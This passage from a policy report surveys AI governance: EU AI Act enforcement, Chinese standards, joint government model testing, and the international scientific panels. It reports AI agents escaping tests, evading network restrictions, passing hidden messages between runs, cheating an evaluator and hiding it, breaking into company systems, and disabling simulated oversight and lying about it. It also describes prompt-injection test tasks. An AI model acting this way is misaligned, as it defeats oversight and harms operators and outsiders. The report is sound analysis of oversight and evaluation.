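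The Office also pays contractors to develop tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work in six lots, one of which covers loss of control. If the money were split equally, that lot would get €1.5 million, enough for five or six person-years at $300,000 a year. That could produce a decent set of tests, but the contractors could not also run them on every new model.

#### Political pressure and the July amendment

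The companies most likely to face a fine are American, and the US government objects strongly to European fines. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Officials deciding whether to fine OpenAI have to consider the effect on trade as well as the evidence. Some Europeans already think the Office is too timid. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

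The amendment of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened other parts of the Act but left intact the rules for general-purpose models and the Office's powers over their developers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Its main effect on the Office was to add to the AI systems it supervises, which now include those whose provider built the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

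### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The expected investigations depend on whether the Act covers incidents during testing, which is legally unsettled. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reported that lawyers doubt the Act applies, because both companies' models broke out during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

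The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Including development would mean little if everything before launch were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not count.

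The Commission's position is strongest if the model was already on sale when it was tested, because the exemption as written does not apply in that case. If the model was unreleased, the developer has the better argument. A court may have to decide, which could take years.

If the developers win, the Act will have a large gap. Companies test and use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before launch, often with safeguards switched off, and the summer's worst incidents occurred during this period. The EU could still question a company about a model after launch, but would have no say over how the company contained it before then. Closing the gap would take another amendment, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue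 AI?* (2026).

### China's standards and draft law

China regulates AI mainly through government measures that technical committees turn into detailed standards. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from a group of agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The standards committee TC260 specified what the assessment should include, first in a technical document in 2024 and then in a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

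The standard is much more specific than the EU's Code. It lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Officials can easily check these figures, and companies know exactly what they have to achieve.

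But the test covers what a chatbot writes, including whether it respects political limits, and not what an agent does. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, a failure rate that would be intolerable in an agent with internet access. Like the EU's duties, the assessment relies heavily on the company, which can conduct it before officials review it.

These binding tests don't cover loss of control, but the second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, treats it as a risk and calls for measures to prevent it. The framework has no legal force, but Chinese committees have quickly turned earlier guidance into standards, so it is a reasonable guide to which standards they may write next.

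A general AI law has taken longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

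The phrase "whole life cycle" may be the most important part of the announcement. China's current rules on generative AI apply only to models that developers have offered to the public. Standards for training and internal testing could therefore cover the period that the EU may be unable to regulate. So far the announcement is only a statement of intent, and the standards could just as easily deal with data security or content filters.

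### Which technical standards touch alignment

Standards bodies write methods that many companies can follow and auditors can check. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a customer requires them. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance in the meantime.

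| Standard or programme | What it covers | Does it touch alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A voluntary process for identifying, measuring and managing risks | Only indirectly. None of the 12 risks in its 2024 supplement on generative AI is misalignment or loss of control |
| NIST draft guidance on misuse of powerful models | How developers should prevent deliberate harm by users | No |
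| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI, with certification by auditors | Only indirectly. The company chooses the risks and objectives |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | How people can observe an automated system and take over control | Partly. It covers control, not what a system aims to do |
| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | Partly, through human oversight |
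| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic cybersecurity for AI models and systems | No |

ISO and IEC are the main international standards bodies, while CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are their European counterparts. None of the documents in the table explains how to test whether a frontier model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. The Code of Practice goes further than any of them.

A certificate can give false reassurance about how a company's models will behave. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and 18 months later its Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project. This doesn't mean the auditors made a mistake, because they had checked whether the company had a system for managing risk, not whether its models would behave safely.

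Standards bodies have partly avoided alignment because a standard should describe a method that experts agree works. An ISO standard also usually takes about three years to develop. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about 200-fold growth over those three years. Until the science is settled, test methods are better written as short guidance that a national institute can revise within months.

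### Developers that grade themselves

Critics argue that rules lag so far behind the science that developers end up assessing their own compliance. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a version of this argument in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wrote that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also found, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities.

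A developer that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest. It chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much risk to accept, but it earns money from the model only if it concludes that the model is safe enough to sell. Even without lying, it could reach that conclusion by stopping the tests after a few hundred clean runs, or by not reporting how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

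Defenders of the EU's approach reply that the developer knows the model best, and that a law with fixed tests would be obsolete within a year. A general duty to assess risk can become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. Self-assessment also creates a written record, and a company can be fined for sending the Office false information. Since August the Office has been able to test a model itself, so it doesn't have to accept the developer's assessment.

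This is a convincing defence of how the rules are written, but it depends on inspections that the Office has yet to announce. The Office could start them without a large staff. Suppose a developer reports 100 test results and 10 are false. If the Office reran 20 chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. Even 10 reruns would give it a 67% chance. A company that expected such checks would have much more reason to report honestly.

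Reruns would not reveal that a developer had chosen tests its model was bound to pass. The Office would have to write its own scenarios to find that out, and keep them secret until it used them, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. It has the legal power to do this and has paid for some of the preparation. With 38 people working on AI safety, it could probably test only a few models a year this way, so it should begin with the developers whose agents have already escaped.

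## Testing AI models jointly with other governments

Ten governments have published three joint tests of AI models, the last in July 2025. The tests showed that small differences in method can change a score by several points, and that AI graders are unreliable, particularly when they judge agents. There is no sign that any test covered an unreleased model, and none was a proper alignment evaluation.

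### Why governments test together

A minister who receives one institute's score cannot tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the way the institute ran the test. If a second team runs the same test and gets a different score, the two teams can look for the cause.

Joint testing also covers more languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) argues that safety checks have to work for everyone, not just English speakers. English-speaking countries have their own reason to care, because an attacker can use a translation program to put a harmful request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards.

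Companies could also benefit. Before the International Network first met in November 2024, the European Commission described the eventual aim as "complementary testing" among members. This presumably means that members would divide up the tests and rely on one another's results, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test for each member.

### The International Network

The Network consists of nine countries and the EU, and its first chair was the US. According to CAISI, members agreed at the launch to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information more widely.

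Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, so it helps shape the work and leads the drafting of guidance. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. That focus is narrower than before, because members now describe their goal as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do, not what it tends to do.

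The US has largely withdrawn from the joint tests but still helps write the methods. It helped lead the first exercise, only commented on the hacking results in the second, and took no part in the third, although the testers used CAISI's code for one of the hacking benchmarks. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". For testing, the US seems to prefer working with Britain alone, as it did on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

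### How a joint exercise works

The procedure has changed a little each time, but a full exercise now has six steps:

1. Members agree on the question, the tasks and the settings. The settings include the wording of the instructions, the length of answer allowed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.
2. Each member translates the tasks into its languages, usually by machine, and native speakers correct the result.
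3. One or more teams run the tests on shared software, such as Singapore's Moonshot or UK AISI's Inspect.
4. An AI model grades each answer.
5. Native speakers grade the same answers, preferably without seeing the AI model's grades.
6. The teams compare the grades and read the records to find out why they differ.

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
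| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Singapore; UK for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents; two unnamed downloadable models for hacking |
| Main tasks | School mathematics, reading, and general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of private information; 119 hacking tasks |
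| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |

### The pilot: three teams and one model

The pilot used easy public tests because its purpose was to see whether three governments could get the same score. Each team tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the American team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

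The teams then shared their code and read one another's records. They traced the discrepancy to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much room the model had to write out its reasoning. After they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores probably also comes from method rather than luck, since both teams put the same questions to the same model.

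On the reading test, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, the teams used different instructions on purpose. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The model scored 73.3 when the British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, 77.5 when the Singaporean team gave it four examples, and 82.7 when the American team refined the instructions and told it to reason step by step. Someone who compared one model's British score with another's American score could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

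Only the US ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were always in English, which may have widened the gap.

### The multilingual exercise

Members translated over 6,000 prompts for the second exercise, and Singapore ran them on two downloadable models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but does not identify which was which. In every language, both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results.

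Some individual results were weaker than those averages. At least one model responded acceptably to jailbreak attempts in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The most common disagreement arose when the model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model mentioned possible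 legal problems but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' early summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), linked such disagreements mainly to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures do not fit this explanation well. Japanese has plenty of training data but had the most disagreement, while Kiswahili has much less data and was among the four languages with the least disagreement. An institute therefore cannot guess in which languages an AI grader will fail, and needs people to check a sample in every one.

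A correct translation can still produce a bad question. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal.

Britain led a separate hacking test of Mistral Large, with 800 attempts at one benchmark in English and Korean and 130,000 at another that France had built. The teams had learned from the pilot and agreed on instructions and software in advance, which made the results quicker to review.

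### The exercise on AI agents

Nine members, all but the US, took part in the third exercise. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, in which agents used simulated tools so their actions could not affect anyone. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

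*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Behavior was slightly safer in English overall, but not for every model or type of task.

These low pass rates exaggerate the danger, because agents that refused a harmless task also failed it, and some agents failed because they could not work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such practical failures. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. The smaller model did 8% better in Farsi than in English on tasks about private information. Canada's team concluded that this was because the model was worse at carrying out planted instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe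 as its Farsi improved.

#### Human and machine graders

Two AI models graded the agents, but both were unreliable. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of task. The AI graders were usually too lenient, for example treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans.

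An institute that relied on such graders alone could be badly misled. If an agent really passed 23 of 100 tasks and the grader wrongly passed another 30, the institute would publish a pass rate of 53%.

Machine error explains only part of the disagreement, because human graders also differed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Better procedure may also explain some of the increase in disagreement since the multilingual exercise. At the graders' request, the organisers had moved the machine's grades off the main grading sheet, so people were less likely to copy them.

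#### The hacking tests

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models on hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the score most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature lowered one model's scores, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one. Their detailed results point to model E, whose average score on one benchmark fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

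Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. That result is out of date for the best models, since Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens in April 2026. Testers should still find the point where more tokens stop helping, and repeat this for each new generation of models.

Some failures came from faults in the tests. One task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Better hackers could have worked around many of these problems, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have blamed all the failures on lack of skill.

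### Who runs the tests

Most members contribute translation and grading while a few run the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's recorded role in all three exercises. Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules. Published reports may leave out some of what the smaller contributors did.

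This division of work makes the exercises a weaker check on results. In the pilot, three teams ran the same mathematics test, which is how they found the errors. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests, and only Japan and Australia repeated them, each in one language. If Singapore's software had mishandled the answers in Farsi, Canada's graders could have noticed odd text but could not have rerun the test to find the cause.

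Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. For downloadable models, computing power is harder to get than access. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly reported dedicated computing power. A richer member could lend it some cheaply. But Adan and colleagues warn that extra resources will not make an institute independent if others still decide what counts as harm.

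### What members have agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement from San Diego, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they build it;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat them;
- match the settings to the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its normal performance;
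- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make the test realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Most trained researchers would already accept these basics, but writing them down was worthwhile because three expert teams had disagreed by more than six points on school mathematics.

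The more useful result is the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which members completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the instructions, and 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends checking AI graders against people, keeping full records, and reporting any remark by the model that it is being tested.

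The guidance also advises switching off internet access unless a test needs it, so that models cannot look up the answers. UK AISI, which coordinates the Network, announced the guidance on 23 July. Two days later, agents in UK AISI's own hacking test began acting against real people through an open internet connection. UK AISI had not taken the precaution that the Network was recommending to others, though the guidance would not strictly have applied to this test. It leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents, and the advice on internet access was meant to prevent cheating rather than harm to outsiders.

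Members left San Diego with five open questions, and three have since had a response. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers, each of which gives one member's view:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone.
- Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks.
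- France's advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision their test will inform, run a light test first, and go deeper only if it finds something.

The other two questions are whether every test should be based on an explanation of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how flexible a standard report template should be.

### Alignment and unreleased models

The vague or risky tasks in the agent exercise came closest to testing alignment, because an agent could do harm that nobody asked for, such as posting a user's password. But the grading rules counted such harm as a failure to understand the task, and the tasks were not designed to tempt the agent to break a rule. The openly harmful requests tested safeguards against misuse, and the planted instructions tested resistance to attackers. In at least seven English runs, the agents also seemed to detect that their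 surroundings were simulated, which would have made even a well-designed alignment test hard to interpret.

The 2026 guidance does not fill this gap. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift, and propensity evaluations, its term for tests of how a model is likely to behave. Members say they will turn to agents next, which could bring their work closer to alignment.

The models in the pilot and the multilingual exercise were all downloadable, which suited research on methods because any member could run them. The larger model in the agent exercise was not downloadable, but nothing in the published report suggests that it was unreleased. The Network has therefore not yet saved any company from having to repeat a test. Early access to models still depends on each government's own arrangements. In September 2026, the White House asked for American reviewers to see new models before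 UK AISI does, which makes shared testing less likely.

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, although agents have improved a lot since then. In the next exercise, several members could run the same alignment scenarios on a downloadable model and see whether they agree on how often it misbehaves.

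## Assessing the science and negotiating between governments

Two international groups of scientists now report to governments on the risks of AI, and Yoshua Bengio leads or co-leads both. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. In September, a UN panel concluded that the main risk factors for loss of control had appeared together in a real system. Governments have agreed on much less. Their summit declarations are voluntary, and the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

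### How a scientific assessment works

A scientific assessment sets out what researchers know, such as how often AI agents deceive their operators and how good the evidence is. Governments negotiate over what they will do, who will pay, and who may inspect whom. Better evidence rarely settles a negotiation. Two governments can agree that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking outsiders but disagree about whether to allow it because one of them hosts the company that sells it.

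Combining scientific assessment with negotiation between governments can damage both. A government has a reason to dispute findings that would support a policy it dislikes, and scientists who want a particular policy have a reason to overstate their confidence.

Most assessments go through five steps:

1. Governments give the group a mandate, which sets its subject and deadline and whether it may recommend policies.
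2. A chair, a group of governments or an international body chooses the authors.
3. The authors decide what counts as evidence. In AI this includes how far to trust companies' research on their own models.
4. Governments and other reviewers comment on drafts.
5. The group publishes, with or without governments' approval.

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its member governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. Each cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but an AI assessment that took six years would no longer describe current models.

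### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and has final responsibility for it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a full draft. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", so no government has a veto. They mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, which lets readers see how much of a claim rests on developers' own research.

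Britain has the most influence in practice. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at UK AISI, and the British government owns the copyright. The United States is not on the list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers, although many American researchers helped write the edition and American companies reviewed it.

#### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

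They found early signs of the abilities in laboratory tests. Some models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied files to a new server after being led to believe they were its own code and weights. But agents still failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

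Experts disagree more about the risk than about these results. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. They do not take a side or give a probability.

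The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The text does not necessarily represent either adviser's views, so their involvement does not mean they agree on the risk. A minister can use the three conditions as a checklist but will not learn from the document how much to spend on preventing them.

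#### The reliability of tests

Bengio and colleagues reached firmer conclusions about testing. They found that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards, because some tests reward shortcuts and testers cannot foresee every way that people will use a model. In one study, models trained to sound warmer made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

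The 2026 edition, published in February, uses evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date. It describes agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed some of its attempts at The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two results are not directly comparable, but a minister who relied on the report that summer would have been badly prepared. The team had published two short updates in autumn 2025 to deal with this problem.

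### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325. The Panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue. Under the resolution, both cover only non-military uses of AI, and the Panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

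The Panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The UN Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

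The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US mission called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Governments had also argued about how independent the Panel should be. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link that would let governments guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, represented the developing countries in these talks, so he is well informed but not neutral.

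Both sides agreed on protecting the Panel from the influence of technology companies, but Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Excluding them would have deprived the Panel of people who know how companies build these systems. But governments left the rules of procedure out of the resolution because they could not agree on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the Panel handles such conflicts of interest.

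#### The first report

The Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. It covers seven areas, including AI science and security, the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said in the press release that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, put more emphasis on the commercial forces driving the technology.

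The Panel estimated faster progress than the Safety Report did. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over a year, task length would grow roughly threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

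According to UN News (2026), the Panel also found that companies conduct many of the safety assessments of their own technology, and that stronger independent evaluation and common standards are needed. The second finding, unlike the first, is close to a policy recommendation, although most of the Panel's members would probably consider it uncontroversial.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the definition of AI in the *Preliminary Report* leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Such definitions can matter because officials often copy them into law. But the report traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, so the problem seems to be inconsistency more than a refusal to hold people responsible.

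#### The brief on loss of control

The second publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines how OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests between May and July 2026. The agents got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to cover this up, and broke into some OpenAI and Hugging Face systems, all without step-by-step human direction.

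In the press release, Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the three conditions in the Safety Report. But the Panel uses a looser definition, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Safety Report's definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents had clearly gone beyond their operators' direction, but people did stop them, so the incident does not meet the Safety Report's definition. Differences between the two documents may therefore reflect their definitions rather than a change in scientists' views.

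Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would prefer that governments apply ordinary corporate liability. They are right that a company is responsible for what its agents do during tests, but the Panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The two explanations are also compatible, because better containment would have stopped the agents but would not explain why they tried to get out.

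The brief contains no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. Two days after its release, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions", and he called for action (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Scientists are entitled to advocate policies, but governments that oppose this one may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel's findings as his opinions.

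### The Panel and the Safety Report compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A request from governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | A General Assembly resolution |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 appointed members with two co-chairs |
| Governments' influence on the text | Their nominees comment but cannot veto | None intended |
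| US government | No nominee listed for the 2026 edition | Voted against the appointments |
| Speed | One full edition a year, with short updates in 2025 | First report in three months, and a brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI outside military use |

The Panel has more political authority because almost every country can vote on its appointment. The Safety Report has a longer review process and more technical detail, which makes it the better source on how far to trust a test. The Panel can respond faster, but its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it published the first brief as an unedited advance version.

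Bengio helps lead both groups, and they draw on much of the same research. If both reach the same conclusion about loss of control, that is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The Panel could reduce this problem by having another member lead its work on the subject.

### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 delegates. According to 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), its four priorities were the opportunities and effects of AI, help for countries with less capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The meeting was for discussion and produced no binding agreement.

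China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also spoke of "digital sovereignty", meaning that a country should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (*China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 闫, 2026). China can win support from developing countries in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. Chinese companies make many of the downloadable models those countries can afford.

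The United States opposes giving the UN this role. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". That position still allows agreements among a few governments, such as the testing arrangements between the American and British institutes.

Developing countries have a more practical concern. Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and write standards, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). A government that cannot test models itself has to trust the developer or another government. Song presented open-source AI as a way for these countries to meet local needs, although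 safeguards are hardest to maintain on downloadable models.

The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

### Developers' reports to the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The risks developers should look for include models that copy themselves or train other models, but the code sets no test for either.

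The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe in their own words how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and fund safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true.

It released the first 20 reports in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not, so the reports are a poor guide to the whole industry. Using the same questionnaire for a school and a frontier developer also limits how specific the questions can be.

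The companies' answers to the OECD also contain little about alignment. The largest developers mostly summarised safety policies they had already published, which covered dangerous capabilities in more detail than misaligned behaviour. The OECD does not ask how often, in tests, a company's models deceive users, exceed their instructions or recognise that they are being tested. If it asked for those three figures, and for the number and type of test runs used to produce them, outsiders could start to compare companies. The answers would still be unverified, but outsiders could easily see which companies had declined to give them.

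### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025.

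The treaty becomes binding only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so a year after it opened for signature. Even once it takes effect, each government may decide whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with companies another way, and it does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security.

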